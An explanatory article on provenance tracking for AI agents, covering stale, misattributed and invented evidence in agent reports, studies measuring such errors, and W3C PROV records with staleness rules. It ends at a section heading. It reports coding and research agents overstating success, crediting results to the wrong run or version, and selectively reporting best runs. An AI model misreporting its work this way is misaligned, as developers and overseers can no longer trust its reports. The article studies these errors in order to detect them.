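# Provenance tracking for AI agents: telling fresh evidence from stale

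## What stale evidence is and how an agent comes to report it

Provenance tracking for AI agents means recording where an agent's results came from, so that a person or another program can later decide whether those results still support what the agent reported. An AI agent here is a language model that runs code, reads and writes files, and calls other software. It works on an assigned task for minutes or days and then writes a report, often with nobody watching the steps in between. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that the report becomes the main account of what happened for the developer who accepts the work and for the next agent that picks it up.

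An *artifact* is any stored product of the work, such as a file, a log, a trained model or a dataset. A *claim* is a checkable statement in the report, such as "the new model scores 0.91". The *evidence* for a claim is the artifact or observation that the agent offers to support it. *Provenance* is a record of what produced an artifact, when, from which inputs, and who was responsible. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) explains that this record helps people judge whether a piece of data is reliable.

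A *content hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, to hash the files its agent touches. If one character of a file changes, the hash changes, so a matching hash means matching contents. A matching file name is not enough, because a program can overwrite a file and keep its name. File size and modification time are also weak evidence, and the assistant does not accept them as proof that a file is unchanged.

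Most methods for this kind of tracking are older than agents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, made PROV so that different systems could publish and exchange provenance. Researchers built scientific workflow systems to run long chains of computation and record how each result came about. Programmers wrote build tools to turn source code into working software while redoing only the steps whose inputs have changed.

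### The metrics.json example

Suppose an agent is trying to improve a classifier. At 10:00 it runs `eval.py`, which tests the trained model in `model.pt` on the data in `test.csv` and writes the accuracy, 0.91, to `metrics.json`. At 11:00 the agent retrains the model and overwrites `model.pt`. At 11:30 it reports that the new model scores 0.91. It took the number from `metrics.json`, which was last written at 10:00.

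The script did run and produce 0.91, and `metrics.json` is intact. Its hash is the same at 11:30 as at 10:00, so a check for tampering passes. But the hash of `model.pt` has changed from A at 10:00 to B now, and `metrics.json` records neither. If the script had written "accuracy 0.91, model hash A" into the file, a reader could have compared A with B and seen that the accuracy came from an earlier version of the model.

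The claim could still be true, since the new model might also score 0.91, but the agent has no grounds for it. When Yang and colleagues classify agents' reports, they treat whether a claim goes beyond what the records establish as a separate question from whether it is false.

Stale evidence is harder to notice than missing evidence. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on open research problems, reprints a log in which an agent announces that all 65 planned runs are complete. Shortly afterwards, a command fails because one run has no `metrics.json`, and the agent then lists which runs are still pending. An old `metrics.json` would not have caused that failure. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) draws the same distinction and gives an example of stale evidence. An agent verifies that some ported code behaves like a reference version and notes the result. Later,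 a revised reference changes the value of one entry in a lookup table. The project still compiles and every import still works, but the note is now wrong.

### Three questions inside "is it fresh?"

Someone who asks whether a result is fresh may want to know any of these:

- Does the result describe the current state of the thing?
- Did the run named in the claim produce it?
- Is it recent enough?

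The 0.91 in the example does not describe the current state, because `model.pt` has changed. The claim also implies that the number came from an evaluation of the new model, but no such evaluation took place. The number is only ninety minutes old, however, so a team whose only rule was "no results older than a day" would accept it.

The wording of the claim also matters. If the agent had written "the 10:00 evaluation gave 0.91, and I have retrained since", it would have attributed the score to the right run. The score would still be out of date for the current model, but nobody would be misled.

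An old result can also be valid. Suppose the agent had edited only the project's documentation at 11:00. Nothing that `eval.py` reads would have changed, so 0.91 would describe the current model whether the evaluation ran that morning or a month ago. The Go programming language's test command relies on this reasoning. According to Go's *Package test*, when someone runs `go test` on named packages, the command stores the results of tests that pass. If a later call would run the same test program with the same files and environment variables, and uses only certain command-line options, Go prints the stored output instead of running the test, with "(cached)" in place of the running time. Reusing the result is sound as long as these conditions cover everything the test depends on.

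Even a change to something relevant often leaves most results valid. Hsu and colleagues generated test repositories with 96 program behaviours each and then changed the reference code. About 88 of the 96 behaviours looked suspect based on which files had changed, but only about 17 depended on the values or logic that had changed.

The opposite case is a new run that returns old data. Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for evaluating models, can store a model's responses and reuse them. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, it reuses a response when the model name, server address, prompt, settings, available tools and repetition number all match. The name can match even when the model has changed, because many model names are aliases that a provider can point at a newer version. Suppose a user turns caching on and evaluates a model on Monday, the provider points the alias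 at a newer version on Wednesday, and the user repeats the evaluation on Thursday. The new log is dated Thursday but contains the answers from Monday. UK AISI recommends explicitly versioned model names for this reason.

Inspect's stored responses also expire, by default after a week. An expiry time limits how long a change can go unnoticed, though it doesn't detect the change. This is useful when the thing under test can change without altering any file the agent could hash, as with a live service or a model behind a provider's interface. In the `metrics.json` case, every input is a local file, so comparing hashes would work much better than any age limit.

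An experiment on agents that manage computer networks shows how these questions are separate. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) took one successful run from each of three tasks and replayed it with evidence that was clean, came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record, or was left over from before a network fault. A checker that examined only the content of the evidence accepted all 27 bad cases. A checker that also applied fixed rules about source and freshness rejected all 27 and accepted the nine clean cases. This perfect score is weak evidence of performance in the field, because the experiment used only three runs and the researchers planted the faults themselves. The content-only checker's failure is easier to generalise, since a record of a healthy network has the same content after the network breaks as it did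 before.

Evidence can be insufficient even when all three questions have good answers. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) counts a coding agent's repair as supported only if, among other conditions, the latest pass on each required check is tied to the hash of the final source code, which rules out passes from before the last edit. One repair met the standard and was still wrong. The agent was supposed to fix an explicit "flush" command, which pushes waiting output through, but it added a flush to every write and left the command broken. The test passed because it checked only that a flush had happened at some point. Hsu and colleagues store the strength and freshness of evidence as separate values, so evidence can be recorded as strong but stale, or fresh but weak.

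### Stale, misattributed and invented results

Evidence is *stale* when something it depends on has changed since it was produced, or when it has passed its age limit. A real result is *misattributed* when an agent credits it to the wrong run, object or version. The 0.91 is both stale and misattributed. An agent can also misattribute a result that isn't stale. For example, it might train a baseline and a new model, evaluate both, and copy the baseline's score into the new model's row.

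Yang and colleagues sort misattribution in coding agents' reports by what the agent mixed up, such as the object or the version. One agent confused two objects when it edited a list on a settings page but reported changing a different part of the interface, the one the user had asked about. Another confused versions when it pushed a fix and reported that the fix was "already on that PR". The PR, or pull request (a bundle of proposed code changes), had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. The `metrics.json` error is also a confusion of versions.

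An *invented* result is one that no run produced, which can be hard to establish. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had annotators trace numbers in papers written by research agents back to the agents' own files. The annotators labelled a number "not found" if nothing in the files supported it, and used a separate label for numbers that appeared only in connection with a different experiment, metric or run. The researchers decline to call the "not found" numbers fabricated, because an agent may compute a value and never save it. The audit rubric in *RIDAR* (2026) is stricter. It counts a result as fabricated if the work has no execution record at all, and as misdescribed if the work was real but a recorded log or result contradicts the description. Which rule is fair depends on how complete the record is. A missing entry is strong evidence that nothing ran if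 independent software logs every command, but weak evidence if the only record is the files the agent happened to leave behind.

The distinction matters because the obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for the reported number. This can expose an invented number but is nearly useless against a misattributed one, which is in the files by definition. In the running example, a search for 0.91 finds `metrics.json` and appears to confirm the claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give the example of a reported 0.1000 that matches 24 entries in one agent's files, the closest of which is a configuration setting. They recommend asking which run produced the number.

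### How old results get into reports

There are at least four routes, and an agent can take any of them without intending to deceive anyone.

**An agent may read a file left by an earlier run**, as in the `metrics.json` case. This can happen even when the agent reruns `eval.py`. If the 11:15 run crashes before writing anything, the agent's next command can still read the `metrics.json` from 10:00. An agent can also report a number from a file that came with the project. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce results from machine learning papers, and they classified a few runs as "Echoed a shipped number". Their grading gives no credit for this, because the number has to come from an experiment that the agent ran itself.

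*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a related problem in a 65.5-hour trial of two agents. The researchers found more than a dozen cases in which a signal of success referred to the wrong object, including a simulation that exited normally after a fatal input error. They adopted a rule that success must be judged from the artifact produced. The rule helps with the simulation, but it would not catch the old `metrics.json` unless someone also checked which run had written it.

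In a **cache hit**, the agent runs a new command but gets a stored answer, as can happen with `go test` or Inspect. Go marks stored answers, but the agent can lose the mark when it processes the output, for example by only counting the lines that begin with "ok".

Long tasks often run over several sessions, and an agent starting a new session relies on notes from the last. A note such as "evaluation done, accuracy 0.91" is accurate when the agent writes it. Hsu and colleagues observe that such notes record where a claim was checked but not the content it was checked against, so the next session cannot tell whether the claim is out of date. Supplying newer information does not reliably fix this. *STALE* (2026), a study of agents' memories, found that an agent can retrieve updated evidence and still reason from the old version.

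Checking the outcome seems to help much more. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents out-of-date experience of how to use their tools. When agents used the old method and did not read the result back, 183 of 184 runs failed, and failed runs nearly always ended with a message that the task was done. When agents used the old method but did read the result back, 94 of 97 runs succeeded. The agents chose whether to read back, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

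Notes can also become wrong when the artifact they describe changes. Brueckner and colleagues describe a notebook entry that cites a figure. The agent later fixes a bug and regenerates the figure, so the entry now points to a different image from the one it described. Their software labels each file current, stale or unverified, and flags citations older than the file's latest version.

**A new check may cover an older deployed version.** In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health result existed, but it named an older commit, meaning an earlier version of the code. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

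## How often agents report old or misplaced results

Yang and colleagues measured how often coding agents' reports contain errors, using 500 sessions drawn at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. They took one report from each session that had one, and kept 435 after excluding those that were out of scope or that they could not classify. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something specific that the records did not establish, but not merely because there was no test.

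The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. Their published accuracy figures for a detector, which they tested on most of the same reports, imply that roughly one in five individual claims was unfaithful.

The 37% covers errors of every kind, many of them unrelated to old or misplaced evidence. For example, one agent updated a form and reported "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still worked the old way. The figure may also be too low for this sample, because a report counted as clean if its doubtful claims could not be settled from the records. It is uncertain how far the figure applies elsewhere, because the developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their session logs, so they are probably early adopters, and the sample contains no private company code.

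### How many errors involve the wrong version

To see what kinds of errors agents make, Yang and colleagues used a different set of 339 claims from agents' reports. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Two authors independently sorted the claims by type of error. Some claims fell under more than one type, so the counts add up to more than 339.

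| Type of error | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% |

Thirteen of the 28 misattributed claims confused one object with another, 12 confused versions or states of an artifact, and 3 gave the wrong source for a piece of information.

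Multiplying 37.24% by 8.3% gives about 3%, but the true share of reports that misattribute evidence could be higher or lower because the two figures come from different samples. The 37.24% is a share of randomly chosen reports, while the 8.3% is a share of errors that a user had noticed and an agent had conceded. Users are less likely to notice that a passing test belongs to an earlier commit than that a button doesn't work, so misattribution could be more common among unchallenged errors. Yang and colleagues also left out 56 challenged claims because they could not establish the state of the work from the records, and confusions of version seem especially likely to end up in that group. On the other hand, a confusion of version is easy to prove once someone compares two commits, which might make agents quicker to admit it.

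The 12 wrong-version claims include the two described earlier, the "deployed and healthy" report and the fix "already on that PR". In the first, the service was healthy, so an uptime monitor would not have caught the error. Only the commit named in the health result showed it.

In the second case, the agent successfully pushed its fix to the branch, but by then new commits on the branch no longer reached the merged code. Searching the merged code for the fix's commit would have exposed the error.

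The count of 12 depends on how the researchers defined each type. In a similar case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the pull request lacked the work the user expected. Yang and colleagues counted this as overstated success instead, because the agent had not finished the delivery. Probably more than 12 reports, then, would lead someone to rely on the wrong version.

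Clearing up a challenged claim of any type took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. In the slowest tenth of cases it took more than 32 minutes.

### Misplaced numbers in research papers

Agents that write research papers seem to have more trouble, though the standard is stricter. *Into the Unknown* asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers each, and told them that every number had to trace to an entry in their logs. A judge model graded the 135 submissions and failed 114 of them on integrity, where a single violation was enough. It found that 85 submissions reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

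Six agents each had contradictory numbers in 11 to 14 of their 15 papers, compared with five papers for Claude Opus 5.5, three for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for caution. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, 12 passed on integrity, compared with 6 under the original judge. OpenAI's agents were the most reliable by a wide margin under both judges, so the ranking of developers seems more reliable than the failure rates.

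Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 individual numbers from 18 of the submissions:

- 158 came from the result that the paper described.
- 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic.
- 6 had no support in the files.
- 45 were settings or extraction errors, so they were not claims about results.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The researchers had deliberately oversampled numbers that their automatic checker approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81% of unsupported numbers. Their weighted estimates suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results lacked proper support, but 18 submissions are too few for a precise figure.

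The wrong-source numbers include these:

| What the paper reported | Where the number occurred in the files |
|---|---|
| The proposed method's error, 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| The proposed method's fidelity, 0.9992 | The baseline's fidelity |
| An average over three random seeds | The value for a single seed |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

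"Wrong source" is a much broader category than "stale". The baseline's 0.9992, for example, could be an hour old and still describe the current baseline correctly. Some stale numbers could also pass as properly supported. An annotator who checked the 0.91 against `metrics.json` would see a matching accuracy and no model version. The study therefore doesn't estimate how many numbers were out of date.

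There is also reason to doubt that four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced rather than invented. As a control, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, so that 0.4583 would become 0.4590, and searched the files for the altered values. About 88% still matched something, because the agents' folders contained so many values. An invented number would usually match something too, and an annotator could then label it "wrong source". A share of 81% to 89% is about what one might see even if the agents had made up every unsupported number.

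The match with 1.57 seconds looks like a coincidence, since an agent has no obvious reason to copy a timing into a claim about circuits. The baseline's fidelity is a more convincing case of misattribution because the claim is about the same quantity. Still, the study doesn't establish how many of the unsupported numbers were misplaced and how many were invented.

### Making evidence stale on purpose

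Another approach is to change something while an agent is working and see whether it fetches new evidence. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) paused coding agents partway through a task, saved their state, and ran them twice from that point, once undisturbed and once with a change relevant to the task. An agent normally got credit only if it succeeded in both runs.

All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of undisturbed continuations and 25% of changed ones. In ten of the 120 scenarios, the change made the tool that supplied evidence about the task start returning an outdated result. The agent had to get evidence about the current state before accepting its work as complete. Every system scored zero on these scenarios.

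That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang and colleagues describe two of the scenarios in detail, using runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the agent edited the code and ran the available tests but never switched the tool back to current evidence. In the other, it switched the tool back, made a correct edit and ran tests, but never requested the new evidence. In both, the agent also failed the undisturbed continuation, so it could not have received credit however it handled the stale evidence.

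The scoring also depends on whether the agent made a particular kind of query, so an agent could fail even if it tested the current code and described the result accurately. The benchmark shows that agents seldom refreshed their evidence in the required way, but it does not measure how often they presented old results as new.

A scenario on the web framework Express is somewhat more informative because the agent passed the undisturbed continuation. In the changed version, the evidence came from a different session. The agent's repair worked and passed the original task's tests, but the agent never corrected the link to the wrong session. It also failed for another reason, which was that it edited files outside the permitted area.

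Old material in an agent's context may be part of the difficulty. Huang and colleagues gave five systems a notice that something had changed, then added a refreshed view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the overall score by 6 to 9 percentage points. Removing the old conversation brought the largest gain in four of the five systems, but because it came last, its effect may depend on the earlier steps. Even with all three, no system scored above 18%.

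### Noticing that time has passed

Evidence sometimes goes out of date without any visible event, which is hard for a language model to detect. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that the model does no computation while it waits for input, so it cannot tell whether a minute or a week has passed unless something in the input gives the time.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models call a tool again when they should. In each test conversation, the model had already used a tool to look something up or to take an action such as making a booking. After a short, medium or long gap, the user asked a question that depended on the earlier result. Human annotators judged whether the model should call the tool again or answer from that result. The researchers kept only the cases where the annotators were confident.

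The score is the average of a model's success rates on cases that needed a new check and cases that did not. A model that always or never checks again scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

Timestamps led most models to call tools more often, even when the old answer was still good. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests they treated the number of messages as a rough sign of how old the answer was. A one-line reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Training on examples of the task produced large gains in the small open models tested.

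Those models are now old, and *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked more recent agents how long their own finished runs had taken. When the session still contained time cues, such as timestamps in logs, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without the cues, its estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 2.6. So these agents can work out elapsed time when they have time cues, but *AgentTime* did not test whether they use it to decide that an old result needs checking again. A good sense of time also would not have helped in the `metrics.json` case, where the score was recent but the model had changed.

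Instructions can go out of date just as results can. Many projects keep a file that tells coding agents how to work in the repository. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents follow outdated files even when the current code contradicts them. At the database company Supabase, an instruction file listed version 18 of the React library for 13 days after the dashboard had moved to version 19. The paper points out that such a file reaches the model as instructions, while existing code arrives as tool output, which models learn to treat only as information. An outdated statement can therefore influence an agent more than the fresh evidence against it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined three outdated lines in depth and found that all three had survived later edits to their files.

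### What the errors show about intent

These studies show little about why agents make false claims. Yang and colleagues compared claims with records, which can show that a claim was wrong but not what led to it. The agents' admissions don't establish the cause either, since an agent that concedes a mistake after a user objects may just be accepting the correction.

Some of the evidence points to carelessness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the original grades from *Into the Unknown* and found that papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers traced to records. Hard-coded results would suggest open cheating, but papers failed only 1% of the checks for them. The benchmark's researchers also inspected 64 runs by hand and found that agents had been too lenient in checking their own work in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 left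 four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then based its completion check on the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete.

That looks like an honest mistake, but a deceptive agent could produce the same files, and would have good reason to avoid hard-coding a result, which is easier to spot. Knowing whether the errors tend to favor the agents would be more informative. Careless copying should hurt their results about as often as it helps, unless the agents checked disappointing numbers more carefully. The labels that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used don't include the direction of the errors.

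An agent's transcripts can also provide evidence that result files lack. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, an evaluation in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely disclosed the selection. The transcripts showed that the agents were aware of what they were doing.

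## Recording where a result came from with W3C PROV

Catching the `metrics.json` error requires a record of which version of the model the evaluation read. The W3C's PROV standard, published in April 2013, provides a shared way to write such records. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the vocabulary, PROV-N is a notation for writing records as short lines of text, and PROV-CONSTRAINTS gives rules for checking whether a record is consistent. The standard covers only the form of the record, so other software has to capture the facts.

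### Entities, activities and agents

In PROV, an *entity* is anything whose history someone wants to record, such as a file, a car or an idea. An *activity*, such as a run of `eval.py`, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions.

W3C lists people, organisations and running software as common types of PROV agent and notes that there are others, so an agent need not be an AI. The researcher who sets a task, the company that employs the researcher and the language model that edits the code can all be agents in one record. The record can also state that the language model acted on the researcher's behalf, in which case the researcher keeps some of the responsibility.

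These relations connect the three types:

| Relation | PROV-N form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | `used(a, e)` | Activity a began to use entity e |
| Generation | `wasGeneratedBy(e, a)` | Activity a finished producing e |
| Derivation | `wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1)` | e2 is a transformation or update of e1, or something built from it |
| Attribution | `wasAttributedTo(e, ag)` | PROV agent ag bears some responsibility for e |
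| Invalidation | `wasInvalidatedBy(e, a)` | Activity a destroyed e or otherwise ended it |
| Specialization | `specializationOf(e2, e1)` | e2 is a more specific form of e1, such as one version of a file |

Derivation is a stronger relation than usage. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. The standard has no test for telling derivation from mere usage, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

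A *revision* is a derivation in which the new entity keeps substantial content from the old one. The new `model.pt` would be a revision of the old one if the AI agent had continued training from the old weights, but probably not if it had trained from scratch and reused the file name.

An entity in PROV must have some fixed aspects. When a traffic light changes from green to red, for example, PROV treats the green light and the red light as two entities. A file before and after an overwrite should likewise be two entities, even though its path is the same. PROV's specialization relation can then link each version to the file in general.

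### The metrics.json example in PROV-N

Here is a short record of the example. Names that begin with `ex:` are the user's own, names that begin with `prov:` belong to the standard, and single letters stand in for full hashes.

```
entity(ex:model, [ex:path="model.pt"])
entity(ex:modelA, [ex:hash="A"])
entity(ex:modelB, [ex:hash="B"])
specializationOf(ex:modelA, ex:model)
specializationOf(ex:modelB, ex:model)
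entity(ex:script, [ex:path="eval.py", ex:hash="C"])
entity(ex:testdata, [ex:path="test.csv", ex:hash="D"])

activity(ex:eval1)
used(ex:eval1, ex:script, -)
used(ex:eval1, ex:testdata, -)
used(ex:eval1, ex:modelA, 2026-12-01T10:00:00)
entity(ex:metrics, [ex:path="metrics.json", ex:hash="E"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:metrics, ex:eval1, 2026-12-01T10:00:40)

activity(ex:train2)
wasInvalidatedBy(ex:modelA, ex:train2, 2026-12-01T11:00:00)
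wasGeneratedBy(ex:modelB, ex:train2, 2026-12-01T11:00:00)

agent(ex:assistant, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
entity(ex:claim, [prov:value="the new model scores 0.91",
                  ex:about='ex:modelB'])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:claim, ex:metrics)
wasAttributedTo(ex:claim, ex:assistant)
```

A program can find the mismatch in five steps:

1. Read `ex:about` on the claim. The claim is about `ex:modelB`.
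2. Follow `wasDerivedFrom` from the claim to its evidence, `ex:metrics`.
3. Follow `wasGeneratedBy` from `ex:metrics` to the run that wrote it, `ex:eval1`.
4. List what `ex:eval1` used, and keep the entity that is a version of `ex:model`. This is `ex:modelA`.
5. Compare the results of steps 1 and 4. They differ, so the evaluation did not test the model that the claim is about.

The query works only because each version of the model has its own entity. If the recording software had named entities by file path and used `ex:model` for every version, steps 1 and 4 would both return `ex:model`, and the claim would pass.

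The user also has to add two of the attributes that the query relies on. PROV reserves attributes for a label, a location, a role, a type and a value, but has none for a content hash. It also has no way to state what a claim is about or whether the evidence supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, adds "support" and "contradict" as relations because PROV has no counterpart for either. In the example, somebody has to work out that "the new model" means `ex:modelB`, and if they get it wrong, the query will check the wrong thing.

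### What the ordering rules catch

De Nies (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, sets out the rules that a valid record must satisfy. Many of them concern the order of events:

- An activity can use or generate things only between its own start and end.
- An entity's generation cannot come after its use, and its use cannot come after its invalidation.
- If one entity derives from another, the original must have come into existence strictly earlier.

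A checker draws an arrow from each event to any event that cannot come before it. The record is invalid if the arrows form a loop in which at least one arrow means "strictly earlier". For example, a record fails if it lists `ex:metrics` as derived from `ex:modelB` and `ex:modelB` as derived from `ex:metrics`, since each would have to be older than the other.

The checker ignores timestamps because records often combine events from several computers whose clocks disagree. De Nies instead relies only on the order that the relations imply. Software may flag times that look inconsistent, but it does not have to.

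This leaves a large gap. If the record stated that `ex:eval1` used `ex:modelB`, it would still be valid, even though its timestamps would show a run at 10:00 reading a file that did not exist until 11:00. When all the events come from one machine with one clock, a check on the times seems well worth adding, because it is simple and would catch this error.

### Changing an input has no effect on the result

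The example record marks `ex:modelA` as invalidated at 11:00. In PROV, this means that the old version ceased to exist and no activity could use it afterwards. The invalidation doesn't affect `ex:metrics`, because PROV's rules order an invalidation relative to other events but don't extend it from an input to a result. The closest rule is that a specific version cannot outlast the general thing it belongs to.

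Derivation is not transitive in PROV. If a chart derives from `ex:metrics` and `ex:metrics` derives from `ex:modelA`, a program cannot conclude from PROV's rules that the chart derives from `ex:modelA`.

These choices are reasonable for a standard that records history. One of W3C's examples of invalidation is a Picasso painting destroyed in a plane accident. A photograph of the painting is still a photograph of it, just as 0.91 is still the old model's score. For AI agents, Wang and colleagues redefine invalidation so that an invalidated item stays in the record but can no longer be used to support a claim.

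A user can't find stale results just by looking for those whose inputs have an invalidation event, because PROV assumes that everything ends eventually. According to De Nies, software may infer from any statement declaring an entity that the entity has an invalidation event at some unknown time. A program that applies this rule will add one for `ex:modelB`, even though it is the current model.

### Adding a staleness rule

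A user who wants PROV records to reveal stale results has to supply a rule such as this one:

```
result r is stale if, for some direct or indirect input e,
    hash(e) ≠ hash of the file now at path(e)
```

To apply the rule, a program starts from the result, finds the run that generated it, lists what that run used, and repeats the process for each input. It then hashes the current files and compares the hashes with the recorded ones. In the example, `ex:modelA` inherits the path `model.pt` from `ex:model`, and the hashes differ, so the program marks the 0.91 as stale.

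Indirect inputs matter because an intermediate file may not have changed even when its own inputs have. Suppose the AI agent had drawn a chart from `metrics.json`. That file is the same at 11:30 as at 10:00, so a check that looked back only one step from the chart would miss the outdated model two steps back.

However, following every input as far back as possible can flag too many results as stale. If someone edits the training data after training the current model, the rule marks the model's score as stale, even though the score still describes that model correctly. The program can stop at the model when it checks a claim about that model, but it has to continue back to the training data when it checks a claim about how well the training method works on the current data. This is another reason to record what each claim is about.

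A similar choice is whether to follow `used` or `wasDerivedFrom`. Following `used` sometimes flags a result because of an input that didn't affect it, like the artist's unused paint. Following `wasDerivedFrom` avoids this but misses any influence that the record's author overlooked. `used` is safer for refusing stale evidence, because a false alarm usually just means another run.

The rule cannot give an answer when a dependency has changed but its new content is unavailable. Hsu and colleagues use a third verdict, "unprovable", for these cases. They argue that a system with only two verdicts has to guess here, where a guess does the most harm.

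Build tools have long had rules of this kind, which also determine when to rerun a step. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) says that many agent systems still don't fully specify these rules, so teams either reuse stale outputs or rerun everything. *PACMI* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's stored memories: when one becomes outdated, the method also invalidates the memories that depend on it. The benchmark supplies the provenance graph, so it cannot test how well the method handles missing links. It also always uses the same two-step chain, in which every later memory should be affected, so it cannot measure how often the method discards good memories.

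The timing of the check also matters. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes a test on a pipeline with eight sources, each feeding three artifacts that recorded the source revision they came from. Between planning and the final commit, the researchers reissued one source as a new revision with the same value. A method that listed the affected artifacts at planning time let outdated references through in all eight cases, while two methods that reread the provenance at commit let none through.

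The researchers designed the pipeline to produce this failure, so the experiment doesn't measure how common it is. It is also debatable whether these cases were errors, since no value had changed and they might all have passed a comparison of content hashes. But the result illustrates that a staleness check can itself go out of date, so a program should repeat it just before anyone relies on the answer.

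### Valid records can be false or incomplete

De Nies explains that "valid" in PROV means roughly what logicians call "consistent". A consistent record can be entirely false, as in the variation where the 10:00 run reads the 11:00 model.

The checker can even accept contradictory accounts. Suppose the AI agent reports that `ex:eval1` used `ex:modelB`, but the software that ran the script reports that `ex:eval1` used `ex:modelA`. If both statements go into one record, the checker treats the run as having used two models, which PROV allows. If they go into separate *bundles* (named sets of statements), the checker examines each bundle on its own and never compares them.

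A bundle is an entity in PROV, so the record can include who wrote the bundle and when. This lets a reader prefer the account from the software that ran the script. The authorship statement could be false, however, and preventing forgery requires signatures or similar measures that PROV does not provide.

Wang and colleagues label each link by how it entered the record: the software that ran the step emitted it, a person or model inferred it later, or the AI agent declared it. They consider declared links the weakest. They also note that a log can show that a step received an input, but not that the input changed the outcome. Showing that requires rerunning the step without the input or tracing its influence in some other way.

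Missing statements are harder to notice than false ones. If the AI agent retrains the model with a shell command that the recording software doesn't capture, the record will contain no `ex:train2`, no `ex:modelB` and no invalidation of `ex:modelA`. A program that reads only the record will treat `ex:modelA` as current. Because a missing invalidation shows only that nobody recorded a change, the staleness rule uses a hash of the file on disk instead of relying on the latest entry.

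Hashing doesn't help if the missing statement is a `used` line, because the program has no way to identify which file to hash. Deciding in advance what a complete record must contain partly solves this. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, has a check that lists the required parts of an operation's record and names any that are missing. For an evaluation, the required parts might be a script, a model and a test set. If the record lacked a model, the program would treat it as incomplete and not mark the result as fresh. The check cannot find a missing input that nobody thought to require, such as the version of a software library.

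### Extensions for workflows

PROV is not specific to computing, so several projects have added terms for computational work. ProvONE extends it to scientific workflows and can describe both the steps a workflow is supposed to run and the steps that did run, so a reader can see when a planned evaluation never happened. Workflow Run RO-Crate packages the files from a run with a machine-readable description of the workflow, its inputs and its outputs. It takes most of its terms from Schema.org, a general vocabulary for the web. Its main advantage is that the record stays with the data when the files are shared. Neither ProvONE nor Workflow Run RO-Crate adds a rule for deciding when a result is stale.

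These formats do not have specific terms for prompts or model calls. Some agent frameworks log both, but Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, observe that the logs usually sit apart from the rest of the workflow's records. A reader can see what the model wrote but not which data it affected. PROV-AGENT puts both into one graph by adding subtypes to PROV:

| PROV type | What PROV-AGENT adds |
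|---|---|
| Activity | Workflow tasks, tool runs and model calls |
| Entity | Prompts, responses, model details, scientific data, and records of where a task ran and what hardware it used |
| Agent | AI agents |

A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the AI agent. A tool run uses and generates data, and the graph associates the run with the same agent. When a tool calls a model, the PROV relation `wasInformedBy` links the tool run to the model call. A reader can trace an output file back to the tool run that wrote it, and from there to the prompt and response, as well as to the input data and the tasks that produced that data.

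### How Flowcept captures the record

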